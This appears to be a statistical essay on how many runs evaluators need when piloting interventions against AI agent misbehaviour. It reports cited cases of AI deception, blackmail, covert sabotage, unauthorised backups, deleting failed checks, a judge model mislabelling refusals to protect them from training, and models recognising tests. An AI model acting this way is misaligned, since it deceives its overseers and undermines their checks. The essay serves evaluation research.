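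Lee and colleagues argue that it makes sense to tolerate more false positives in a pilot than in a definitive trial, because the consequences are less serious. A false positive in a definitive trial leads doctors to adopt a treatment that does not work. In a pilot, the main consequence is a wasted follow-up trial, which mostly affects the people who fund it. Lee and colleagues cite proposals to accept a false positive rate of 20% or 25%, counting only errors in the treatment's favour. They recommend showing confidence intervals at several levels, such as 75%, 85% and 95%, and comparing each interval with the smallest effect of interest.

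For the invented pilot, the intervals would be as follows.

| Confidence level | Drop in misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| 95% | −5 to +53 points |
| 90% | 0 to +49 points |
| 80% | +6 to +45 points |
| 75% | +8 to +43 points |

The 80% interval excludes zero, but none of the intervals excludes effects smaller than 10 points. Even by this relaxed standard, the team could not say that the intervention is worthwhile. Sim accepts that using several intervals makes the decision less automatic than using one, but replies that they all depend on the same imprecise estimate.

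To illustrate the risk of relying on a pilot's estimate, Lee and colleagues took a completed trial of leg ulcer clinics and treated its first 40 patients as a pilot. After three months, patients at the clinics scored 12.8 points higher on a 100-point scale of general health, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 26.6. The 75% interval lay entirely at or above the 5 points that counted as clinically important, which would have justified a full trial. In the full trial, the difference after twelve months was 3.3 points, with a 95% interval from −4.1 to 10.8. The two results are not directly comparable because the benefit may have faded between three and twelve months, but a team that relied on the early result would have expected a larger benefit than the full trial found.

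A Bayesian analysis of the same early data gave a 91% probability that the benefit exceeded 5 points under optimistic starting assumptions, and 58% under pessimistic ones. The result depended heavily on those assumptions because there were only 31 usable patients.

Cancer researchers have used relaxed standards for decades in phase II trials, which test whether a drug is promising enough for a large, definitive phase III trial. Rubinstein (2014) reports in *Phase II design* that they commonly accept a 10% risk of approving a useless drug and a 10% risk of rejecting a useful one, on the grounds that the second mistake is at least as serious. In randomised phase II trials, they occasionally accept a 20% risk of a false positive. One such trial, *Daily irradiation versus irradiation at two- to three-day intervals in stereotactic radiotherapy*, has 35 patients per arm and counts any p-value below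 0.2 as positive. According to its protocol, even a positive result is not conclusive without a phase III trial.

Suppose the invented team had taken this approach and decided in advance to test only for a reduction in misbehaviour, counting a one-sided p-value below 20% as promising. If the intervention cut the true rate of misbehaviour from 40% to 13%, the pilot's power would be 68% instead of 23%. A useless intervention, with a true rate of 40% in both arms, would pass only about 10% of the time, rather than 20%, because Fisher's test is conservative. The team's actual result, with a one-sided p-value of 11%, would pass.

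An intervention that passes the pilot still may not work. Rubinstein calculates that if 5% to 15% of the drugs entering phase II trials are effective, and the false positive and false negative rates are both 10%, only 32% to 61% of positive results will be genuine. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how many safety interventions work.

Opponents can also reply that a pilot is not a phase II trial. According to *Bayesian design and analysis of external pilot trials for complex interventions* (2019), pilots inform the feasibility and design of a later trial, while phase II trials assess potential efficacy and safety. By phase II, researchers have found a safe dose in an earlier trial, and they choose a sample size that will keep the rates of false positives and false negatives below a stated level. A team that ran 45 trajectories because it could afford 45, and was still editing its prompt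 the day before, has done neither. It can use the relaxed threshold only if it fixes the intervention, writes the threshold down and checks its error rates before the first run.

Relaxed standards are easiest to defend when a proper trial is impossible. *Propranolol for familial cerebral cavernous malformation (Treat_CCM)* is the protocol for a pilot in people with a rare disorder of blood vessels in the brain. A conventional trial would have needed 834 patients, far more than the researchers could expect to find, so they planned to recruit 60 and use an 80% one-sided interval.

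### The waterBEST rule

Some trials write the pilot's estimate into a formal decision rule. One is waterBEST, an American trial of whether fluoridated bottled water prevents tooth decay in young children. Sanders, Godebo and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of bottled fluoridated water to prevent dental caries in primary teeth*, describe it as a phase 2b trial but base its sample size on the logic of a pilot. They plan to make one of three decisions:

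- If the estimated benefit is zero or less, and the study had no serious flaws, a definitive trial should not go ahead.
- If the upper 80% confidence limit for the benefit is below the smallest effect that matters for public health, a definitive trial is probably not justified.
- Otherwise, the definitive trial should go ahead, with the pilot's estimate as the basis for its sample size.

In effect, this rule lets the definitive trial go ahead whenever the pilot's estimate is in the right direction, which will happen nearly half the time if the water has no effect. The smallest effect that matters is 1.1 tooth surfaces per child, and with the planned 79 children per arm, the upper limit will lie about 1.0 surfaces above the estimate. The second condition can therefore stop the trial only if the estimate is almost zero or lower, and the first condition already stops it in nearly all of those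 cases.

*Sample size calculations for pilot randomized trials* (Cocks and Torgerson, 2013) describes a popular way of choosing a pilot's size. The pilot is just large enough that, if its estimated effect is zero, the upper limit of a one-sided 80% confidence interval will exclude the effect the main trial is designed to detect. The required sample is proportional to 0.84² for the pilot and (1.96 + 0.84)² for a main trial with 80% power, so the pilot needs 9% as many people. The *CONSORT 2010 statement* points out that researchers who use this method are in effect assessing potential effectiveness, whatever they call the study.

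Some teams judge a pilot only by the direction of the estimated effect. *Efficacy and experience of system constellations in virtual reality (VR)*, a protocol for a trial of a form of group therapy, counts any estimated benefit above zero as support for the feasibility of a full trial. This confuses efficacy with feasibility, since the therapy could help people even if a full trial were impossible to run. Rubinstein makes a related criticism of cancer trials that stop early only if the new drug looks worse than the old one. If the drug is no better, the trial still continues half the time.

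The invented pilot is so small that the second condition never changes the decision. If the smallest effect of interest is 10 points, a lead of even one run puts the upper 80% limit at 14 points or more. The rule would approve 43% of interventions that have no effect and 23% of those that raise misbehaviour from 40% to 50%. It would also stop about 15% of interventions that halve misbehaviour, counting ties as stops.

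The direction of an effect is a better guide when a team is choosing between two versions of an intervention. Cancer researchers use "pick-the-winner" designs, in which the treatment with the better result goes forward, however small the margin. According to Rubinstein, 29 to 37 patients per arm give a 90% chance of choosing the better of two treatments if their response rates differ by 15 points. If two prompts have true misbehaviour rates of 40% and 20%, a team that runs each one 15 times and picks the one with less misbehaviour, tossing a coin for ties, would find the better prompt 89% of the time. If the prompts are equally good, the team loses nothing by picking either. But one of them always wins, even if neither is better than no intervention.

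### Does the dispute matter for AI agents?

Much of the medical dispute arises because going ahead is expensive and stopping is usually final. Sim accepts imprecise pilot data for some purposes, such as estimating how much an outcome varies, because researchers can revise that estimate during the main trial. But Sim calls going ahead a "largely irrevocable decision".

Most agent experiments are cheap to extend. At less than $2 a run, the average price in Kapoor and Stroebl's benchmark, another 100 runs in each of two arms would cost under $400 before grading. A team that is unsure what to make of 6 against 2 can therefore collect more data instead of relying on a sophisticated rule to interpret it. Such rules matter more when each run costs $100 or when people have to read long trajectories by hand. Even then, the relaxed thresholds are only a way to decide what to test next.

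Sim also objects that the arms of a small medical trial can differ by chance before treatment begins, and mentions a pilot for Achilles tendon pain with eight people per group, where one group had four men and the other had seven. This objection is weaker for agent pilots, because every arm can run the same model on the same scenarios, which avoids this kind of imbalance.

NCCIH's objection about delivery applies at least as strongly. A prompt is so easy to change that the team often later tests a different version from the one in the pilot. If the team sensibly rewrites the paragraph after reading the trajectories, the 6 and the 2 are results for the old version, not the new one.

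Opponents of efficacy estimates are right that a team should not claim an effect based on such a pilot. But the pilot can still help the team decide what to do next, as Lee and colleagues argue, provided that a wrong decision is easy to reverse. The waterBEST rule is hard to recommend for a pilot of this size because it adds almost nothing to checking which arm did better.

### When is a small sample enough?

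Very large effects can be detected in very few runs. If the agent misbehaves in every run without the intervention and in none with it, four runs per arm are enough for a p-value of 3%. Rubinstein cites suggestions that a phase II result needs a p-value below 0.5% before researchers can consider skipping the definitive trial, and the same pattern in six runs per arm would meet that standard. The invented pilot could not have met it, because the agent misbehaved in only 6 of the 15 control runs, and even no misbehaviour in the intervention arm would have given a p-value of 1.7%. The control arm would have needed at least 8 cases.

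As NCCIH notes, a very large and significant effect in a pilot shows only that the true effect is probably not zero, and the pilot may well overestimate the effect's size.

A pilot also needs few runs when the behaviour is nearly deterministic. In Anthropic's blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 96 of 100 runs. If an intervention had no effect in that scenario, a set of three runs would contain no blackmail only about once in 16,000 times. Three runs without blackmail would be convincing evidence that the intervention changed something. They could not show that it would work in a different scenario, or that it made the model better behaved rather than merely unable to finish the task.

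A small sample can also rule out a useful effect. Rubinstein describes Gehan's 1961 calculation that if none of 14 patients responds to a cancer drug, researchers can be 95% confident that its true response rate is below 20%. If the true rate were 20%, the chance of 14 failures would be 0.8^14, or about 4%. Suppose an agent misbehaves in every run of a scenario, and still does so in all 14 runs with the intervention. The team can conclude with similar confidence that the intervention prevents misbehaviour in fewer than a fifth of such runs, and move on to another idea.

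Just as one run can show that a behaviour is possible, one run can refute a claim that it never happens. A single verified trajectory in which an agent reads the added paragraph and then deletes the failed check so that it has nothing to report is enough to show that the paragraph does not reliably prevent that kind of deception. In the invented pilot, the agent still misreported its work in 2 of 15 runs, so the paragraph does not eliminate the problem, and more runs could not change that.

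## What does it mean if nothing bad happened in the pilot?

If graders never find the behaviour they are looking for in a pilot, that can show that the behaviour is not common, but not that it is rare enough to ignore. An agent that misbehaves in 2% of runs has about a 40% chance of completing 45 runs without misbehaving, and at that rate it would misbehave about 200 times in 10,000 real tasks.

In the invented pilot, the agent misreported its work in 13 of the 45 runs. Suppose the graders also looked for worse behavior, such as deleting the failed check to hide the problem, and never found it.

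### How high could the true rate be?

If the agent deletes the check in a proportion *p* of runs, all *n* runs will be clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 45 runs with no deletions, the 95% upper bound on the deletion rate is 6.4%. If the true rate were higher, the team would have had a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one deletion.

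When *p* is small, it is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in a 1983 medical paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their operations had caused no deaths or complications. The paper gives the rule for samples of more than 30. For smaller samples, Browne, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, suggests 3/(*n* + 1.7), which is within about 1% of the exact bound.

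| Clean runs | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18.1% | 20% |
| 45 | 6.4% | 6.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The team can use all 45 runs only for a claim about the three arms together. It has only 15 runs of the agent with the intervention, so the bound for that agent is 18%.

The same problem arises when researchers pool several models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 models 20 times each in a scenario where an AI research agent objects to an experiment it has to carry out. Ten of the models never covertly sabotaged the experiment. Pooling their 200 runs gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the rate of covert sabotage, but that bound applies to the average of the ten models, and the bound for any one of them is 14%.

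An upper bound is also a poor estimate of the rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using it as a cautious estimate can backfire in later calculations. If the team planned its main study around a rate of 6.4% and the true rate was 1%, the study would be far too small. The paper recommends a Bayesian estimate that draws on prior knowledge, because starting assumptions that are supposed to be neutral can produce different estimates. After 45 clean runs, two common ones give average rates of 2.1% and 1.1%. But researchers may have little prior knowledge about a new kind of misbehaviour.

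### How much should a clean result change a reader's mind?

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, answers this with a likelihood ratio. Red-teaming means trying to provoke harmful behaviour from a model in order to find its weaknesses. Kaur defines the *evidential ceiling* of an evaluation as the largest factor by which a single result can change the odds between elevated and acceptable risk, given a fixed testing budget. For a fixed set of test prompts, the most reassuring possible result is a clean one. If the elevated harm rate is *p* and the acceptable rate is *rp*, its likelihood ratio is:

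[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)]^*n*

Kaur mostly sets *r* to 0.5, which means comparing a rate of *p* with a rate of half *p*. The table makes this comparison for 45 runs. A number below 1 favours the lower rate, and one above 1 favours the higher.

| Rates compared | No failures in 45 runs | One failure in 45 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or 5% | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 5% or 2.5% | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| 2% or 1% | 0.63 | 1.28 |
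| 1% or 0.5% | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 0.98 | 1.96 |

A reader who thought harm rates of 10% and 5% equally likely before a clean pilot should afterwards consider 5% about 11 times as likely as 10%. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the lower rate would be only 1.25 times as likely. The ratio approaches 1 as harm becomes rarer, because a clean result is then likely under both hypotheses. For example, 96% of such pilots would be clean at a rate of 0.1%, and 98% would be at 0.05%.

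A team needs 138 clean runs to shift the odds between a 1% and a 0.5% harm rate by a factor of two, and 458 to shift them by a factor of ten. If both rates are a tenth as high, it needs about ten times as many runs. With 45 clean runs, a team can shift the odds between a rate and half that rate by a factor of ten only if the higher rate is about 9.5% or more. Kaur calculates that even a clean result on 100,000 prompts cannot shift the odds by a factor of two if the harm rate is below about 1 in 70,000.

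The size of the shift needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Kaur's example, a regulator starts from even odds and considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator would need a factor of 100, or 915 clean runs at a rate of 1%. A team that is only deciding whether to run another experiment can accept a much smaller shift.

### A clean arm needs a control that is not clean

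The agent never deleted the check in any arm of the invented pilot, so the team has learned nothing about whether its paragraph prevents deletions.

Misreporting is different because the same scenarios provoke it so often in the control arm. Suppose the true rate without the intervention is 40%, and none of the fifteen runs in the intervention arm had contained misreporting. That result would be about 75 times as likely if the paragraph halved the rate as if it did nothing, which is strong evidence from a very small sample.

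More generally, Kaur argues that the value of a failed attempt to provoke harm depends on how often the same procedure succeeds against unsafe models and against safe ones. If it succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% against safe ones, one failed attempt multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. A benchmark comparing harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts to provide equally strong evidence. If the procedure succeeds 85% of the time even against safe models, a failed attempt multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Kaur recommends trying the procedure on a model known to have the problem, and notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the success rate.

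### When does one failure outweigh a clean result?

Kaur also calculates a crossing rate, at which one observed failure and a clean result would move the odds by equal amounts:

*p* ≈ ln(1/*r*) / [2*n*(1 − *r*)]

The crossing rate is about 1.5% for 45 runs and *r* = 0.5. A failure is stronger evidence than a clean result below that rate, and weaker above it. With the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, the crossing rate is 0.13%.

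A pilot with no failures can be stronger evidence about the failure rate than a pilot with one. If the choice is between 10% and 5%, the team should expect 4.5 or 2.25 failures in 45 runs. A single failure is fewer than either, so it favours the lower rate, though less strongly than no failures would. If the lower rate is half the higher, a clean result favours the lower rate more strongly than a single failure favours the higher one only when the higher rate is between 1.5% and about 3.1%.

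These comparisons concern how often an agent misbehaves. One genuine failure is enough to show that it can misbehave at all, while no number of clean runs can rule that out. In Kaur's terms, if a testing procedure produces a false finding 5% of the time, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model is capable of the behaviour by 20. A clean result barely changes those odds when the behaviour is rare.

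In the sabotage scenario, Kimi K2.6 intervened covertly in 1 of its 20 runs, by creating a backup without permission or disclosure. That shows that it can happen, but is hardly any evidence that Kimi K2.6 does it more often than the ten models with no cases. Lynch and colleagues say that 20 runs can show that a behaviour recurs in a model but cannot rank models by rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened covertly in 11 of its 20 runs, which clearly shows that the behaviour recurs in that model.

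The failure does have to be genuine. If an LLM judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless runs, 45 harmless runs have a 60% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The UK AI Security Institute had this problem when it tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) report in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that the judge flagged a small share of runs, and that every flagged run they reviewed was a false positive.

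Researchers can also check a failure by trying to reproduce it, but this works badly for rare behaviour. If the true rate is 2%, there is about an 82% chance that ten more runs would pass without a failure, so reading the original trajectory closely is a better use of time.

### Are large benchmarks big enough?

Kaur calculated the power of eight published evaluation suites to detect a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. None reached the conventional 80%.

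| Suite | Prompts | Power |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 59.3% |

For 80% power, researchers would need about 3,679 prompts per arm with a one-sided test, or 4,670 with a two-sided one. The one-sided figure is about 245 times the size of an arm in the invented pilot. At $2 a run, two arms of that size would cost just under $15,000 before grading.

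The audit is about sample size and doesn't rank the suites by quality. Kaur assumed the same harm rates for every suite, although the suites measure different things. XSTest measures whether models refuse harmless requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The results also depend heavily on the assumed rate. If the starting rate is 8%, half of the suites have enough power to detect a drop to 4%.

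Comparing two models is harder than putting an upper bound on the harm rate of one. If none of 299 prompts produces a harmful response, researchers can rule out a harm rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence. Seven of the eight suites have at least that many prompts, but none has the 2,995 needed to rule out a rate of 0.1% or more.

A model can look safe and still produce rare harms. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when sampled once per request, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when sampled 10,000 times per request.

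They also developed a way to estimate such rates with fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful answer by how probable it is under the original model relative to the altered one. This method, called importance sampling, can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answers. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, but repeatedly shift their sampling towards partial answers that seem to be heading for the rare event.

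Kaur acknowledges that the limits on what a clean result can show would change if an adaptive method needed fewer samples than direct testing. Angell and colleagues have shown that their method needs far fewer samples for single answers to known requests. But it requires access to the model's internals, and their experiments did not cover long agent trajectories. A team that can only send prompts to a commercial model still has to do more runs or use scenarios that provoke the behaviour more often.

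### Why a clean pilot does not establish safety

NCCIH lists assessing safety as a common misuse of pilot studies. For most treatments it funds, the suspected harms are minor or rare, so a small pilot is unlikely to detect them. It makes an exception for extreme cases, such as a death or repeated serious adverse events. If researchers find a problem, they should report its rate in each group with a 95% confidence interval. Finding no problems does not show that the treatment is safe.

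A pilot in which nothing bad happened is weak evidence against rare harms, but it can be strong evidence against common ones. If earlier versions of an agent deleted checks in 20% of runs, 45 clean runs would be convincing evidence that the new version does so less often. The team could report that it found no deletions in 45 runs and that rates of up to 6.4% remain plausible, but not that the agent is safe.

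Souly and colleagues are similarly careful, calling their results "initial evidence" against a tendency to sabotage in Claude Opus 4.5, which they tested before its release. They add that a model might sabotage research only when confident that nobody would catch it. Two of the four models in the study frequently refused to do the research. A team calculating an upper bound should leave refusals out of *n*, as it would runs that fail early.

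A deployed agent may also get many attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a 2024 evaluation in which two Gemini models attempted a dangerous task with four steps. Researchers had started each model ten times from a prepared point before each step, and each model had failed all 40 times. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used these results to calculate how many attempts at individual steps a model could make with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the whole task stays below 1%.

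If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and the record covers at least 169 attempts. If the agent keeps the steps it has completed, it needs only four successes in total, and the record covers only 10 attempts. A pilot in which nothing bad happened is therefore less reassuring when the agent can save its progress and try again.

### What the calculations assume

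These calculations treat the runs as independent, but the 45 runs come from only five scenarios. In the extreme case, every run of a scenario has the same outcome, so the team has only five observations and the upper bound is 45%. Kaur warns of a similar mistake in red-teaming, where a hundred prompts from an expert who adapts each one to the last reply should count as a single trial.

The scoring rule must also stay fixed, because it determines what counts as a failure. In another scenario, Lynch and colleagues tested whether agents would help a company founder conceal fraud. They counted a failure only if the agent tampered with company records, not if it merely sent investors a misleading notice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no failures in 20 runs under this rule, but it might have had some under a broader one. In the sabotage scenario, the same model intervened without authorisation, though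 openly, in 11 of 20 runs, so the absence of failures in the fraud scenario did not extend to a different kind of misconduct.

Missed failures weaken the bound further. If the judge detects only half of all deletions, 45 runs without a flag are consistent with a true rate of up to 13%. Researchers also can't assume that the judge's errors are random. Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge transcripts in which a model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. When they told it that transcripts labelled non-compliant would be used to train this behaviour out of future models, it wrongly labelled 82% of the refusals as compliant.

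Finally, the agent must behave in the test as it would in real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to tell test transcripts from real ones. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time. This shows that they can recognise tests when asked, but not that they behave differently as a result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on this as mixed: one study found that explicit awareness of a test had little effect on open-weight models, while another found that it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often.

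If an agent behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the bound can become almost meaningless. Suppose the agent recognises 80% of the pilot's runs as tests. Zero deletions in 45 runs would then be compatible with a deletion rate of up to 32% when the agent believes the task is real. If it recognises every run, more runs of the same kind will not help.

Evaluators already discount clean results when a model may have recognized the test. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and warned that recognition of tests may have weakened the alignment assessment's results. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, tested early versions of the same model. According to Anthropic's system card, as quoted in an online post by Ivanov, Apollo found no egregious misalignment but did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment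 without substantial further experiments, because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

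## How many independent observations do 45 trajectories contain?

The 15 runs in one arm, three of each of five scenarios, are worth between 5 and 15 independent observations for estimating how often the agent misbehaves, and probably about 6 to 8. Runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike, so a second or third run adds less information than the first run of a new scenario would. The sample size is only five for a claim about scenarios in general, and for a claim about a training method it is the number of models the team trained, which is often one.

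### Three runs of one scenario

The intraclass correlation measures how alike the runs of one scenario are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if they always have the same outcome. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and the agent misbehaves in 40% of runs. Then the chance that it misbehaves in a given run is 70% if it misbehaved in another run of the same scenario, and 20% if it didn't.

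The effect on the sample size follows from the variance of a sum. If each run has variance σ², three independent runs have a total variance of 3σ². A correlation of ρ adds 2ρσ² for each of the three pairs of runs, which makes 3σ²(1 + 2ρ). For *m* runs per scenario, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With three runs and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 2, so 15 runs are only as informative as 7.5 independent ones.

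| Correlation | Design effect | Effective runs per arm | 95% interval for a rate of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 15 | 20% to 64% |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 10 | 17% to 69% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 7.5 | 15% to 72% |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 6 | 13% to 75% |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 12% to 77% |

The true correlation may well be above 0.5. When Arawjo ran six models five times each on nine benchmarks, the median correlation between runs of the same item was about 0.75. But those benchmarks consist of short questions, and an agent that takes dozens of steps has more chances to act differently each time, so its runs may be less correlated.

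### What the team gains by using the same scenarios in every arm

The design effect above applies to the misbehaviour rate in one arm, but the team mostly cares about the difference between arms. Every arm runs the same five scenarios, so an especially tempting scenario raises the rate in all three arms, and much of its influence cancels out when the team subtracts one rate from another.

The correlation between runs of the same scenario in different arms, ρ′, determines how much cancels. The design effect for the difference is roughly 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ − *m*ρ′. With three runs and ρ = 0.5, it falls from 2 to 1 if ρ′ is one third, and to 0.5 if ρ′ is also 0.5. The comparison can then be more precise than the usual calculation for 15 independent runs implies. But this extra precision requires the intervention to work about equally well in every scenario, which a team with five scenarios can hardly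 check.

The table shows three very different sets of results that would each give the same totals of 6 and 2. The interval treats the drop in each scenario as one observation. The first p-value comes from a sign-flip test, which swaps the two arms' labels in every possible combination of scenarios and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one. The second comes from shuffling individual runs between the arms within each scenario.

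| Misbehaving runs in each scenario, without → with the intervention | 95% interval for the drop | p-value, counting scenarios | p-value, counting runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 → 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 | +8 to +45 points | 12.5% | 23% |
| 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 → 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | −8 to +61 points | 25% | 14% |
| 3, 3, 0, 0, 0 → 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | −27 to +81 points | 50% | 5% |

The uncorrected interval was −5 to +53 points. The p-values in the last row differ so much because shuffling runs tests whether the intervention changed anything in these five scenarios, while counting scenarios tests whether it helps in scenarios like these. Most of the benefit came from one scenario, where misbehaviour fell from three runs out of three to none. That drop is evidence of an effect within the pilot, but a single scenario is little evidence about similar ones. A team that hopes to use its paragraph outside the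 pilot needs evidence from the test that counts scenarios.

Five scenarios can't provide much evidence. Even if misbehaviour fell in every scenario, the sign-flip test could not give a two-sided p-value below 6.25%, because there are only 32 ways to swap the labels and at least two of them always give a difference as large as the observed one. I would trust the p-value of 12.5% more than the interval in the first row, which excludes zero but assumes a normal distribution that can't be checked with five numbers.

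What counts as one observation also matters in much larger studies. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested a training constraint meant to reduce a model's misalignment. Treating the 195 test items as independent observations gave a one-sided p-value of 3.3%. But the items came from only 75 distinct questions, and treating each question as one observation raised the p-value to 5.2%, even though the estimated effect was larger.

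Repeating some questions more than others can also change the measured rate. One of Nadaf's misaligned models answered eight questions 50 times each and 75 others four times each, in each of three training runs. Its misalignment rate was 23.0% across all answers but 27.7% when every question had equal weight, because the eight questions supplied 57% of the answers. The invented pilot runs every scenario equally often, which avoids this problem unless some scenarios crash more than others.

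### One model and one wording

The pilot used one model, one wording of the added paragraph and one neutral text in the control arm. Its 45 trajectories therefore contain no information about how much the effect varies across models, wordings or neutral texts, and using the same scenarios in every arm doesn't change that.

A neutral text can have a larger effect than one would expect. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) describes an experiment in which a small model learned from maths examples to put its final answer in a box. After training on the examples alone, the model also boxed its answers outside maths 10.3% of the time. When each training answer began with a sentence stating the rule about boxes, it did so 94.5% of the time.

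Then they replaced that sentence with a neutral one, "This is one question from a larger set of problems." The model still boxed 62.5% of its answers outside maths, and they have no explanation for this. With other neutral sentences, the figure ranged from 21.5% to 44.5%. Depending on the control sentence, irrelevant text could appear to account for 13% of the gain or for 62% of it. This was a training experiment, and neutral text in a prompt may have a different effect, but a team that tests only one neutral prompt can't tell how much its result depends on the wording.

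### When the intervention changes the model

If researchers train an intervention into a model, each training run counts as one independent observation of the training method. Two runs with the same recipe can produce different models, because a random seed determines details such as the order of the examples. A team that trains one model and records 15 trajectories from it has 15 observations of that model, but only one of the training method.

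Nadaf's experiments on emergent misalignment show how large the differences can be. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misaligned on unrelated questions. Nadaf trained a model three times on insecure code and three times on the same code presented as teaching material. An LLM judge scored 400 answers from each of the six resulting models.

| Training data | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
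|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 5.25% | 4.25% | 2.25% | 3.9% |
| The same code as teaching material | 6.0% | 8.0% | 7.75% | 7.3% |

Suppose someone had only the first and third models in the top row, and believed the third had received a safety intervention. The intervention would seem to have cut misalignment by more than half, with a p-value of about 4%, even though both models came from the same recipe. These two models differ the most of the three, and part of the gap between them is sampling error. With 400 answers each, identical models' misalignment rates would vary with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point, compared with 1.5 here. Halfway through training, the three rates were 4.25%, 1.75% and 2.75%, so the third model did not consistently have the lowest rate.

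The comparison between the rows depends even more on the unit of analysis. Pooling 1,200 answers for each kind of training data gives a p-value of about 0.04%. Counting each model as one observation gives 10%, the lowest possible value with three models per group. The difference is also in the opposite direction from the one found in earlier research, where the teaching material largely prevented the misalignment. I would want more training runs before trying to explain it.

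More answers per model cannot solve this problem. If researchers train *k* models and collect *n* answers from each, the variance of the average is:

τ²/*k* + σ²/(*kn*)

Here τ² is the variance between training runs and σ² is the variance between answers. A larger *n* shrinks only the second term. For the same reason, as Nadaf points out, an interval from resampling the test questions shows how the result might change with other questions, but not with another training run.

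Many studies still train only one model per condition because training is expensive. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) uses one seed for each of its 104 combinations of model and training set, and states that its uncertainty estimates do not capture all the variation between training runs. Drake and Eberstadt's *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) uses four seeds to study an internal pattern linked to misaligned behaviour, and names variation between seeds as its main remaining uncertainty.

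The training data may also be a sample of one. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly made models misaligned and then realigned them, and found that the results were highly sensitive to minor properties of the data. According to Nadaf, the models had seemed to become immune to further misalignment, but this disappeared once the safe answers were matched in length.

Very large effects are less vulnerable to variation between seeds. The boxing result, a rise from 10.3% to 94.5% averaged over three seeds, is far too big for seed differences to explain. Where de la Fuente and Conmy had only one seed, they describe the results as strong evidence of an effect's direction but not as precise estimates of its size, which seems about right.

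### Thousands of observations in Wink

*Wink*, the system that corrects misbehaving coding agents, shows how the same problem arises within a trajectory. Researchers at Meta ran its misbehaviour detector on live traffic, checking each trajectory every five steps. In one arm they only recorded the verdicts, while in the other Wink also sent the agent corrective guidance whenever the detector found a problem.

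The detector flagged 18.61% of 3,864 checks without guidance and 15.14% of 4,168 checks with it. A standard test for two proportions gave a p-value of 0.003%. But that test assumes the checks are independent, and they came from only 711 and 759 trajectories, an average of about 5.5 checks per trajectory.

Checks within the same trajectory were almost certainly correlated, because the detector reads the whole trajectory up to the current step, so each check covers everything the previous one did. The published totals are not enough to redo the test by trajectory, but we can calculate how its result would change at different levels of correlation.

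| Correlation between checks of one trajectory | Design effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.003% |
| 0.25 | 2.1 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 2% |
| 0.75 | 4.3 | 5% |
| 1 | 5.5 | 8% |

The table assumes that all trajectories have the same number of checks. If their lengths vary widely, a few long trajectories supply much of the data. If the standard deviation of the lengths is as large as their average, a correlation of 0.5 is enough to raise the p-value to 9%.

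The measurement may also be biased. Wink adds its guidance to the trajectory, where the detector can read it at the next check. If the detector is less likely to flag a problem that Wink has already given guidance on, the rate will fall in the guidance arm even if the agent ignores the advice.
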